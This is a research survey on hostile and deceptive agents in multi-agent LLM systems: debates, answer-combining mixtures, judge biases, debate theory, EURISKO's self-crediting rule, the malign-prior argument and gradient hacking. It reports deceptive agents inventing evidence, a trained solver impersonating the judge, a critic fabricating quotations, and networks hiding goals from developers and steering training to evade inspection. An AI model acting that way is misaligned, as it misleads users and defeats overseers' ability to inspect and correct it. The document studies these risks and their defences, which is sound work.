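A hostile agent can mislead honest agents that run the same model. In another test, Nilayam and colleagues made one of three Llama-3.1-70B agents hostile. They took the problems that all the honest agents had answered correctly at first, and counted how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer. This happened in 14 per cent of cases without a hostile agent and in 31 per cent with one. When an honest gpt-oss agent replaced one of the two honest Llama agents, the figure fell to 6 per cent.

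The fall from 31 to 6 per cent overstates how well gpt-oss protected the remaining Llama, because gpt-oss itself counted as one of the honest agents, and a stronger model is less likely to give up a right answer. With GPT-4.1, a hostile copy raised the rate of lost answers on the same problems only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent. It turned 78 right final answers wrong, but it also turned 78 wrong ones right. Replacing an honest copy with gpt-oss lowered the rate of lost answers to 5.4 per cent. On science problems, the hostile copy raised the rate from 0.4 to 7.3 per cent, and the replacement lowered it to 2.6 per cent.

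Nilayam and colleagues also varied how the hostile agent argued, from giving a wrong answer with no reasoning to giving a long false derivation. GPT-4.1 agents lost between 5 and 10 per cent of their right answers. Better arguments didn't consistently increase the loss, so a confident wrong answer was apparently enough to mislead the agents. However, the agents could check these mathematical claims themselves, which is harder with questions of judgment.

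### Group size, ability and length

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* varied the number of hostile peers. One agent read short opinions from five others, once, and then made the decision. All six were copies of the same model. These are the deciding agent's scores on difficult humanities questions:

| Hostile peers out of five | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
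|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 45% | 35% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 22% |
| 4 | 32% | 19% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 1% |

A single hostile peer made almost no difference, but a majority of three did serious harm. The Llama agents that lost half their right answers to one hostile agent were in groups of three and revised their answers four times. Each therefore had only one honest peer and was shown the false answer repeatedly.

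OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, was also vulnerable to a majority. On questions where the right answer was that the text didn't contain the information, it scored 99 per cent with two hostile peers and 67 per cent with three. The deciding agent was instructed to base its answer on the others' responses and not to explain its reasons, which may have made all these results worse.

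More capable hostile peers were more persuasive. On a broad set of difficult questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30 per cent when its three hostile peers were copies of itself and 23 per cent when they were the larger Qwen2.5-14B. It scored 25 per cent against three GPT-4o peers, which are more capable still, so models may find arguments from their own family especially convincing. With one hostile peer, replacing the copy with Qwen2.5-14B lowered the score by only about one point.

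The length of the hostile peer's argument affected accuracy on some tasks. The honest peers wrote one sentence each, and the single hostile peer wrote between one sentence and three paragraphs. On questions about race and ethnicity whose answer was in the text, the longest argument lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 91 to 81 per cent. On difficult science and mathematics questions, it made less than half a point of difference. An operator can remove this advantage by giving every agent the same word limit.

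GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open models in these experiments are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. More capable agents might be harder to mislead, but they aren't necessarily more independent. In a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, Qwen2.5-32B agents adopted their peers' most common answer 95 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the 7B version. Some of that increase may be sensible, since the majority is more often right when the agents are better models.

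### Defences

The simplest defence is to vote without discussion, which limits a hostile agent to its own vote. If the agents need to reconsider, each can revise its answer alone before the vote. This takes less computation than debate and was at least as accurate in Bertalanič and Fortuna's main tests. But a much better agent then can't share its knowledge with the rest. In a vote, two Llama-3.1-70B agents that made the same mistake would outvote gpt-oss. In a debate, the honest gpt-oss agent raised the Llama agents' accuracy from 44 to 70 per cent in one round. Voting without discussion is therefore most attractive when the agents are about equally good, or when some of them come from suppliers the operator doesn't trust.

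Honest agents are less likely to all make the same mistake if they use different models, and a strong honest model can keep the others from giving in. But each additional supplier might be hostile or compromised. Zhu and colleagues increased variety without new suppliers by sampling ten answers from one model and starting the debate with the five that differed most. With Qwen2.5-7B, the five included a right answer 91 per cent of the time, up from 79 per cent. If the ten answers came from agents with different owners, however, the same rule would favour a hostile agent's answer because nobody else had given it.

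A system can also weight agents by their track records. In Jin, Ma and colleagues' (2026) *Remember and Reweight*, each agent keeps a memory of past debates and whether the answers were right. During a new debate, it retrieves similar cases and scores each peer by how often that peer was right in them, giving more weight to cases where the peer's response resembled its current one. Suppose a peer's responses in three past cases have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to its current response, and it was right in the first and third. Its score is

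(0.9 + 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.7

The agent then sees a "high confidence" label on responses from peers that score above 0.55 and a "low confidence" label on responses from those below 0.45. Jin and colleagues proved that such weights can weaken a mistaken majority. If three agents share an error and each has a weight of 0.5, they pull the others towards it about as strongly as one and a half agents would. The proof assumes that agents apply the weights exactly, but in practice the system can only show the labels and rely on the model to take them into account.

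Some evidence suggests that models respond to such labels. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's stated track record swayed all three of their models more than its professional status did. The operator must therefore supply the record, because a hostile agent could invent its own. Even a genuine record doesn't protect the group from an agent that answers accurately for months and then lies once.

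The remaining option is to train agents to keep a right answer under pressure. Zhu and colleagues rewarded their agents for answering correctly after reading the others' answers and for stating their confidence accurately. Starting from the same first answers, the trained Qwen agents corrected more of their wrong answers and kept more of their right ones than untrained agents. The test included no hostile agent, so it doesn't show whether such training would protect a group from one. Agents trained to hold firm might also ignore a peer that is right. The Llama-3.1-70B agents' accuracy rose from about 44 per cent to 71, which couldn't have happened if they had refused to change their minds.

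## Can a component win over the model that judges or combines the answers?

When a combining model writes the final answer, a component only has to persuade that model. Mixture of Agents (2024) is the best-known system of this kind. It has no router, so every model works on every question. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested a three-layer version in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*. Three models first answer the question separately. Three more models each receive the question and all three answers, and each writes an improved answer. A combining model then turns the improved answers into the final one.

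In this design, each answer is text in the combining model's prompt and has no assigned weight, so its influence depends on how persuasive it is to that model. An operator can measure an answer's influence by changing the answer and running the model again, but can't set it in advance.

Operators accept this because a model that combines answers can do better than a vote. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), the best combining method beat majority voting on competition mathematics and on a broad multiple-choice test, though voting did about as well on yes-or-no questions. A combining model can also merge essays or advice, where there may be no identical answers to count.

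### Deceptive agents in a mixture

Wolf and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended questions. A judging model compares each answer with one from GPT-4, and the win rate is adjusted for answer length. The deceptive agents argued for the opposite conclusion and could invent evidence. All were in the second layer, so the combining model, Llama-3.1-70B, read their answers directly.

| Deceptive answers among the three it read | Win rate |
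|---|---|
| 0 | 48.29% |
| 1 | 43.75% |
| 2 | 38.09% |
| 3 | 24.68% |

In the last row, the combining model received no honest answers. Llama-3.1-70B wins 38.1 per cent of the time on its own, so it would have done better without the other agents' answers. A single deceptive agent lowered the win rate more when it was more capable. With Llama-3.1-405B in that role, the win rate fell from 49.2 to 37.9 per cent, which eliminated the gain from combining answers.

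Larger combining models scored higher when all the agents were honest, but one deceptive agent lowered their scores about as much as it lowered those of smaller models. On a reading test, however, larger models lost less accuracy. One deceptive agent lowered accuracy from 98 to 72 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter combining model, from 97 to 88 with 70 billion parameters, and from 99 to 92 with 405 billion. The combining model couldn't see the passage in this test, so it had to rely on the other agents' arguments. The honest agents knew the right answers, which explains the very high scores when no agent was deceptive.

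In the worst case, each agent saw only part of the passage, and one deceptive agent lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 44.3 per cent. Deleting that agent's answer raised accuracy by 45 points, even though this also removed its part of the passage.

An agent can influence the combining model from an earlier layer. With the 70-billion-parameter model, three deceptive agents in the second layer left accuracy at 64 per cent, but three in the first layer lowered it to 23 per cent. The first-layer agents' false arguments passed through all three honest agents in the second layer. Deceptive agents in the second layer read honest answers first, which made their own arguments less misleading.

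Wolf and colleagues tested four defences, each against one deceptive agent. Three of them sort texts into two groups by similarity.

| Defence | Reading test | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92% | 49.2% |
| Attack without a defence | 44% | 37.9% |
| Combine every subset of the answers, then take a majority vote | 61% | Not applicable |
| Combine every subset, then merge only the larger group of results | 80% | 50.1% |
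| Delete the smaller group of answers before combining | 82% | 50.2% |
| Tell the combining model which group each answer is in | 55% | Not applicable |

Three answers have seven non-empty subsets, and the deceptive answer is in four of them, which may be why the subset vote recovered so little. Deleting the smaller group worked best and takes little compute. But it is a form of majority rule, so two deceptive agents with similar answers could get the honest agent's answer deleted.

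### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest test, in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026), used three small models from 2024 and 2025. One or two of the three argued for wrong answers while trying to blend in. The table gives accuracy with one hostile agent, then with two.

| Method | Yes-or-no claims | Medical research questions | General knowledge |
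|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57%, 37% | 44%, 21% | 67%, 43% |
| Combining model | 56%, 48% | 38%, 23% | 73%, 66% |
| Learned error patterns | 81%, 89% | 74%, 84% | 75%, 72% |

The combining model did clearly better than a vote on the general-knowledge questions, but it did worse than a vote on the medical questions when one agent was hostile. It was a stronger model than the three agents, so it may have already known many of the general-knowledge answers.

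The method in the last row uses labelled questions to learn how often each agent makes each kind of mistake, such as saying "yes" when the answer is no. About 25 labelled questions gave most of the benefit. A simpler version learns only how often each agent is right, and gives each agent the log-odds weight from the first section. An agent that is right only 20 per cent of the time gets a weight of log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no". With two hostile agents, this version got 73 per cent of the yes-or-no claims right, compared with 89 per cent for the full method. Both versions use a consistently wrong agent's answers as evidence, which is how the full method could be more accurate with two hostile agents than with one. The method uses only the record of which answers the agents proposed, challenged or conceded, so a persuasive argument gets no extra weight. An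 agent that starts lying later keeps its good record until the operator measures it again, as with other methods based on track records.

*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) tested a newer and larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in several multi-agent systems. Replacing one of three agents with a deliberately wrong one lowered accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions by 2.9 to 10 percentage points, depending on how the agents communicated.

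### Biases that favour a component by accident

A component can win over a judging model without anyone trying to deceive it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour answers because of their position, length or sentiment, and prefer their own outputs to those of other models.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured two of these biases in four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Every family judged answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. The judges chose the first answer 77.8 per cent of the time. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs. Random choices would change it in only half, so randomness alone can't explain this. If a program always lists the answers in the same order, whichever component comes first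 gains a large advantage.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders and counting a reversed verdict as a tie removes the advantage. But more than half of the comparisons in this experiment would then be ties, and some of those ties would hide a real difference in quality.

Judges also favoured answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues compared the support each family's answers got from its own judge with the support the same answers got from the other three judges. This separates bias from quality, since a Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers simply because they were the best on average. Own-family judges gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support, with an average of 6.7. Familiar wording may explain much of this. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent.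 A supplier can therefore gain influence just because the operator chose a related model as the judge. The models tested date from 2024, and the size of the bias may differ in newer ones.

A component can learn through training to win over a judge by writing more. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play two roles before a weaker judging model. A solver answered mathematics problems, and a critic argued that the solver was wrong. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote more and more and came to win almost every time. The researchers attribute this to the judge's bias towards longer text. Nobody had told the critic to write at length, but training reinforced whatever helped it win.

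Repetition can also sway a model that combines answers. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) studied models that answer questions from several retrieved documents. When the documents didn't conflict, the models preferred several paraphrases of one piece of evidence to several independent pieces. Making them reason step by step didn't correct this. In a mixture, two agents that run on the same model could gain this advantage by giving the same answer in different words.

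Adding judges doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61 per cent of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. A panel with a balanced mix of model families can offset judges' bias toward their own families, but not a bias that all its members share, such as a preference for the first answer.

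### The theory of debate before a judge

A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right may still be able to tell who is right about one small point. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this principle to train AI systems. Two debaters defend opposing answers and narrow their disagreement until a person can check what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debater that proposes a large change to a program. Its opponent challenges one function, then one step in that function, and finally the version of a library, which the judge can look up.

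Suppose two debaters disagree about a computation with a million steps. One debater picks the half it says contains an error, then half of that half, and after 20 rounds the judge has one step to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that probably includes many questions the judge could not settle alone. Eloquence makes no difference, because the judge decides by checking the one remaining step. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge checks that step correctly.

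Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 91 is prime. If it were, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater now claims that 91 has no factor between 2 and 30, none between 31 and 60, and none between 61 and 90. Exactly one of these claims is false, and the honest debater has to identify which one.

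Finding the factors is easy for 91, which is 7 × 13. For the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, a similar test is still fast, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. Both debaters then know that the argument contains a false claim, but neither can find it. If the honest debater guesses, the judge will almost certainly check a true claim and award the debate to the dishonest debater.

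Doubly efficient debate, an earlier protocol by some of the same researchers, requires a debater to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. Showing that a very large number is prime by ruling out every possible factor would take far too long, but the honest debater can write out the remainder calculation, which stays short. It can then win with ordinary computing power, even against an opponent with exponentially more. The theorem assumes that a complete argument exists and is short enough to write, so the protocol gives up much of the benefit of narrowing a debate to one point.

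Prover-estimator debate keeps the narrowing but changes who has to find the error:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely each answer is.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it in turn.
5. After d levels of splitting, a person checks the last claim.

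At each level, the prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and otherwise loses the same amount. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither side knows which, and the estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The prover no longer gains from obfuscation, because the estimator doesn't have to find the false subclaim.

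The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, if it can answer every subclaim that might come up and its argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10.

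The other part concerns dishonest provers and doesn't require stability. For any prover, some estimator can ensure that

prover's average reward ≤ P(prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

while an honest prover with a stable argument can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less, as long as η is small. But a small η is expensive. With ρ at 4 and d at 5, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096, so η has to be smaller than that. The theorem's limit on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², which is then more than 16 million. It also grows with 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An estimator may need much less in practice, but the guarantee is most useful for robust arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

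If a prover can find only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are true. The theorem depends on stability, and an error in the original definition of stability invalidated the theorem's first version, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the condition further in terms of fractional block sensitivity, a measure from complexity theory.

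### Do honest debaters win in practice?

Honest debaters have a modest advantage with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for the true answer and the other for the false one. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but they still chose the false answer about 42 per cent of the time. Hearing from a single adviser who might defend either answer didn't improve accuracy.

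Debate had mixed effects on model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79, although the drop could be due to chance.

Debaters can also exploit human biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater's case exploited a bias, such as a preference for longer arguments, and 119 of 188 judges sided with it. Only 2 of the 8 judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with it, but eight people are too few to show that this method protects a judge.

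*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, which favors the true answer when their beliefs are correct. It also found that the debater who speaks second has a strong advantage. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having both debaters speak at the same time.

A critic helps most when it knows more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge the solution. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the solver alone. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In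 the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it could read the critic's opinion. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference. An operator can therefore test in advance whether a critic is likely to help, and can usually end the debate after the critic's first statement.

When Kenton and colleagues trained models to win, a solver without a critic learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or another participant, and its accuracy later fell. Adding a critic with a word limit kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with this critic, 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when it trained on the true answers.

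The critic didn't become honest. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned points only when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solver's work. Debate still improved the solver's answers. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why, but they suspect that the solver keeps learning mathematics instead of persuasion when the judge stays reliable. The word limit that kept the critic from dominating can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error that the judge would otherwise miss.

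## Do influence-seeking components arise without an attacker?

Components can gain undue influence without an attacker, as the critic that learned to win debates by writing more did. They can also do so by changing how a system assigns credit, and the best-known case of this is more than 40 years old.

### A rule that credited itself

EURISKO was a program for discovering new ideas in fields such as number theory, naval fleet design and chip design. It used heuristics (rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often been useful, try generalizing it") and could write new heuristics and change old ones. Each heuristic had a score called its Worth.

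*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes H59, one of the first heuristics that the program wrote. Its Worth quickly rose almost to the maximum, and at first nobody could see why. The reason was that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high Worth. Because it took credit only for successes, its record could look better than those of the rules that had produced the conjectures.

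H59 didn't need a goal to do this. EURISKO produced many rules by altering existing ones and favoured those that scored well, so it would favour a rule that happened to raise its own score. An expert with a small early lead in a router also gains influence through selection, but unlike H59, it doesn't falsify the record used to select it.

Lenat found this type of exploit particularly hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard. He responded by adding a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. In another incident, EURISKO wrote a heuristic that called for deleting all machine-written heuristics. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first the program deleted.

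The program's author describes H59 in a single paragraph and doesn't report how much the rule affected EURISKO's discoveries. But he observed the behaviour directly, and nobody had set out to produce it.

### Rules that pay one another

H59 could claim credit without giving anything up. In the bucket brigade, an algorithm John Holland developed around the same time, rules must pay to act. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) explains how it works. Each rule has a condition, an action and an amount of money called its strength. At each step, the rules whose conditions match the situation make bids based on their strength. The highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules that set up the situation in the previous step. When the system achieves something useful, the rules active at that moment receive a reward.

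Suppose rules A, B and C act in that order, and C's action earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it. B's bid goes to A, C's bid goes to B, and A's bid leaves the system because no rule acted before A.

| After | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 run | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 runs | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 runs | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
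| Many runs | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The reward first makes C richer. C then bids more, which makes B richer, and finally A gets richer too. In the long run each rule bids 50, the full value of the reward. The system has learned that A is useful even though A never receives the reward directly.

A rule can exploit this arrangement by being active at the right moment. If a fourth rule, D, acts alongside C and contributes nothing, it may still receive part of the reward, which lets it bid more and act more often. Holland's system also did not conserve money. If it paid both C and D the full 50, it would create an extra 50, and D's useless action would look as valuable as C's. A later design by Jürgen Schmidhuber conserved money, but its agents could still steal from one another.

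Eric Baum's Hayek machine added property rights. Only one agent at a time owns the right to act, and it sells that right to the highest bidder. The new owner acts, collects any reward and then sells to the next agent, so

profit = reward + next owner's bid − own bid

D can no longer collect a reward for C's action, because only C owns the right to act at that point. If D bought the right earlier, say for 40, and did nothing useful, the next buyer would face the same situation D did and would have no reason to pay more than 40.

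Property rights didn't remove every way to gain influence without merit. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a recent version of Hayek and tested it on a puzzle in which agents copy a stack of coloured blocks. They installed five agents that together can solve any such puzzle, and the system built stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 attempts. They then let successful agents create "children", and progress became much slower. They suspect that the bidding scheme for new agents let the children win every auction, which disrupted the working team. Without the five agents, the system typically stalled at stacks of five blocks, and they concluded that keeping Hayek stable was still "an art".

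*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that agents pursuing profit in such a system would also do what was best for the whole. The proof applies to a version that uses second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, then receives any reward and the highest bid at the next step. If every agent bids what its action is worth to the group, no agent can gain by changing only its own bids, and the group acts optimally.

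The new payment rule created another imbalance. If the two highest bids are 50 and 30, the seller receives 50 but the buyer pays only 30, so the auction adds 20 that nobody paid. Chang and colleagues fixed this by giving each agent an exact copy. The copy also bids 50, so the buyer pays 50. Copies can distort a vote, but in this auction they make the payments balance. The theorem shows that truthful bidding is an equilibrium, but it doesn't cover agents that collude or guarantee that learning agents will reach that equilibrium.

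In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) propose reviving the approach and combining it with language models. In their "wide market", agents trade separate parts of the situation, called goods, so that no agent has to value the whole world. This would allow more specialization, but it reopens the question of who owns what, because agents may see only part of the situation and it isn't obvious how to divide it among them. Calculating prices for many related goods can also be intractable. The proposal assumes a solution to both problems and includes no experiments.

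It also mentions a risk that, in the simpler design with one owner at a time, an owner may hold out instead of selling. The suggested remedy is a small rent. If the rent were 1 per cent of the owner's money per step, an owner that earned nothing would lose about 63 per cent of its money in 100 steps.

### Agents inside a universal predictor

A rule such as H59 gains influence because the system rewards its effects. Paul Christiano has argued that a sufficiently broad predictor could contain components that seek influence on purpose, even though nobody put them there.

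His argument concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which is a Bayesian mixture of all possible computer programs. A program of L bits starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so a program 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. A program's running time does not affect this weight.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), an essay that expands on Christiano's argument, goes roughly as follows:

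1. Some very short programs simulate an entire universe with simple laws.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings with goals evolve.
3. The beings work out that other civilizations might use the universal prior to make decisions, and which parts of their own universe a short program would read out as predictions.
4. They control those parts so that the program predicts accurately and gains weight.
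5. When a prediction will affect a decision they care about, they change it.

The beings would then be acting like a malicious forecaster that builds a good record and misuses it. Their program would be in the mixture only because the mixture includes every program.

The essay estimates how short such a program could be. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, takes about 4 bytes to specify in a suitable programming language. Adding a starting pattern and a way to read the output brings the total to perhaps 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. The essay's guess is that the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information. That would leave plenty of room for programs that specify a universe and also give more detail about which beings in it would want to influence the decision.

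The beings can also concentrate on predictors that favour their universe and on the one decision in a thousand that matters most. The essay guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion predictors favour their universe. Concentrating in both ways would give the beings a billionfold to trillionfold advantage, equivalent to making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter. All these numbers are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them.

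#### Would the program have to be longer?

According to the essay, a program can predict correctly and then lie without containing extra instructions for the lie, which would have reduced its weight. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the decision to lie follows from the goals of beings who evolve there.

#### Computation

To know what to predict, the beings would have to simulate other universes in great detail, and they might prefer to use their computing power for something else. The essay argues that the same computation could give them influence over many universes, and that some civilizations may have far more computing power than others. It also acknowledges that the beings would need more computing power if the predictions depended on precise historical details. A user could therefore use such details to choose a version of the prior, so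 that the beings wouldn't know which version to target.

Another way to make the argument fail is to penalize slow programs, as the "speed prior" does. A program that simulated a universe until intelligent life evolved would then lose most of its weight. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that this probably wouldn't be enough, because a program could reason about such beings in the abstract without simulating them. One commenter asked how the program could know which message the beings had chosen unless it simulated them. The objection has some force, because abstract reasoning might show that such beings exist without revealing their exact message.

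#### Reflection

The log-loss bound for Bayesian mixtures also applies here, so the beings lose their weight if they keep making false predictions. But the bound still allows a few well-timed lies, as in the example of the dam.

The bound also covers only worlds that a computer program can generate. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so a world that contains a predictor using that prior, or reacts to its predictions, falls outside the bound. Some critics conclude that the real fault is that the predictor cannot reason about itself as part of the world, and that a better theory of such reasoning would also remove the malign agents. Others reply that these agents could still lie about decisions whose results nobody checks.

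*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, explains how the same fault could help the beings. The universal prior assumes nothing about where its observations come from, so the source could as easily be the inside of a star as a robot's camera. A program that simulates our universe honestly must therefore use extra bits to specify the source. Simulating only decision-makers already narrows down the source, so the beings need far fewer of these bits. It is unclear whether this saves more bits than it takes to specify their own universe.

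In a review published with *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the danger extends beyond the universal prior to any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, treats its hypotheses as being about its own observations, and can reason about which civilizations might simulate it. She thinks this could include neural networks, but she offers an informal story instead of a proof.

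#### Would such beings bother?

The beings would have to care about what happens in other universes, and they might expect rivals with opposite goals to cancel out their efforts. The essay suggests that 100 equally influential rivals could each intervene at random with a probability of 1 per cent. On average, one would then intervene in each decision, and each could expect about a hundredth of the total influence, which might be worth the effort if the resources at stake were vast. A rival that intervened would still meet at least one other about 63 per cent of the time. There would be nothing to gain by influencing the universal prior if every civilization distrusted it and refused to use it for important decisions, but this protection fails if some civilization uses it anyway.

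*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* finds no obvious logical flaw in the case for malign agents, but lists many conditions that must all hold, including a simple universe, fairly quick evolution, spare computing power and coordination among rivals. It guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. Nobody can run the universal prior to test this directly. The case for malign agents is much stronger as a warning that a predictor's good average score doesn't reveal its members' goals than as a forecast of what any real AI system will contain.

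### What logical induction guarantees

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It takes these probabilities from the prices in a simulated prediction market, where computer programs trade contracts that each pay roughly one dollar if somebody proves a given statement.

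As Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh summarize it, the main guarantee is that no polynomial-time trader can dominate the market. A polynomial-time trader is a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. It dominates the market if it makes unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount. If prices were wrong forever in a way that a fast program could recognize, a trader could profit without limit by repeatedly betting against them. The guarantee rules this out, so any such pattern of errors must eventually fade.

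This limits an influence-seeking trader, but it doesn't make every price safe. A trader could earn $1,000 on easy statements and spend it all to push one important price to a false level. This wouldn't break the guarantee, because the trader's profit is limited. The trader also wouldn't lose its bet until somebody settled the statement, which might take a very long time or never happen.

The guarantee also includes no deadline by which errors must fade, so a user who needs an answer on a particular day can't tell whether the market has run for long enough. It doesn't cover traders that need more than polynomial time.

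### Could part of a neural network protect itself?

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting every parameter to reduce the loss. Gradient hacking is the idea that part of a network could behave in a way that makes these adjustments preserve or enlarge its role.

*A toy model of gradient hacking* uses a mixture of two models. One is good, and its weight is w. The other is bad, has a weight of 1 − w, and varies its loss f(w) according to the good model's weight. If the good model's loss is zero, the total is

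loss = (1 − w) f(w)

Suppose f(w) = 0.1/(1 − w)², so that the bad model gets worse as it loses weight. When w is 0.5, the total loss is 0.20. Raising w to 0.6 increases the loss to 0.25, and lowering it to 0.4 reduces the loss to 0.17. Gradient descent therefore takes weight away from the model that makes no errors. A multiplicative weights algorithm wouldn't do this, because it compares the models' individual losses.

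One commenter doubted that this could happen in any realistic case. The bad model has to have access to its weight and respond to it in exactly the right way, and training has to adjust the weights without changing that response.

#### The case that it is possible

In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger (2019) considers a network that has developed its own goal and is hiding it from its developers. The network could check whether its goal has changed and fail badly if it has. Any small change to the goal would then increase the loss, so gradient descent would leave the goal in place. As long as the goal stays the same, the check doesn't increase the loss, so training would not favor removing it.

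A network could also use this ability to avoid detection. If developers plan to inspect it only once, at the end of training, it might steer training towards a version that behaves just as badly but no longer shows signs of planning to deceive. Hubinger recommends inspecting the network throughout training, which requires inspection methods efficient enough to use repeatedly.

#### The case that it is very hard

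Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that gradient descent adjusts everything that contributes to the loss, including whatever the network uses to protect itself. A simple example shows how this could defeat the check. Let g describe the network's goal, which is 0 at present, although 1 would be best for the task. Let k control how badly the network fails when g moves away from 0:

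loss = (1 − g)² + kg²

If k is fixed at 9, g settles at 0.1, so the check almost succeeds. But k is a parameter too, and when g is 0.1, reducing k reduces the loss. Training therefore weakens the check, which lets g move further towards 1. As g rises, the same reduction in k reduces the loss by more, so the check weakens faster.

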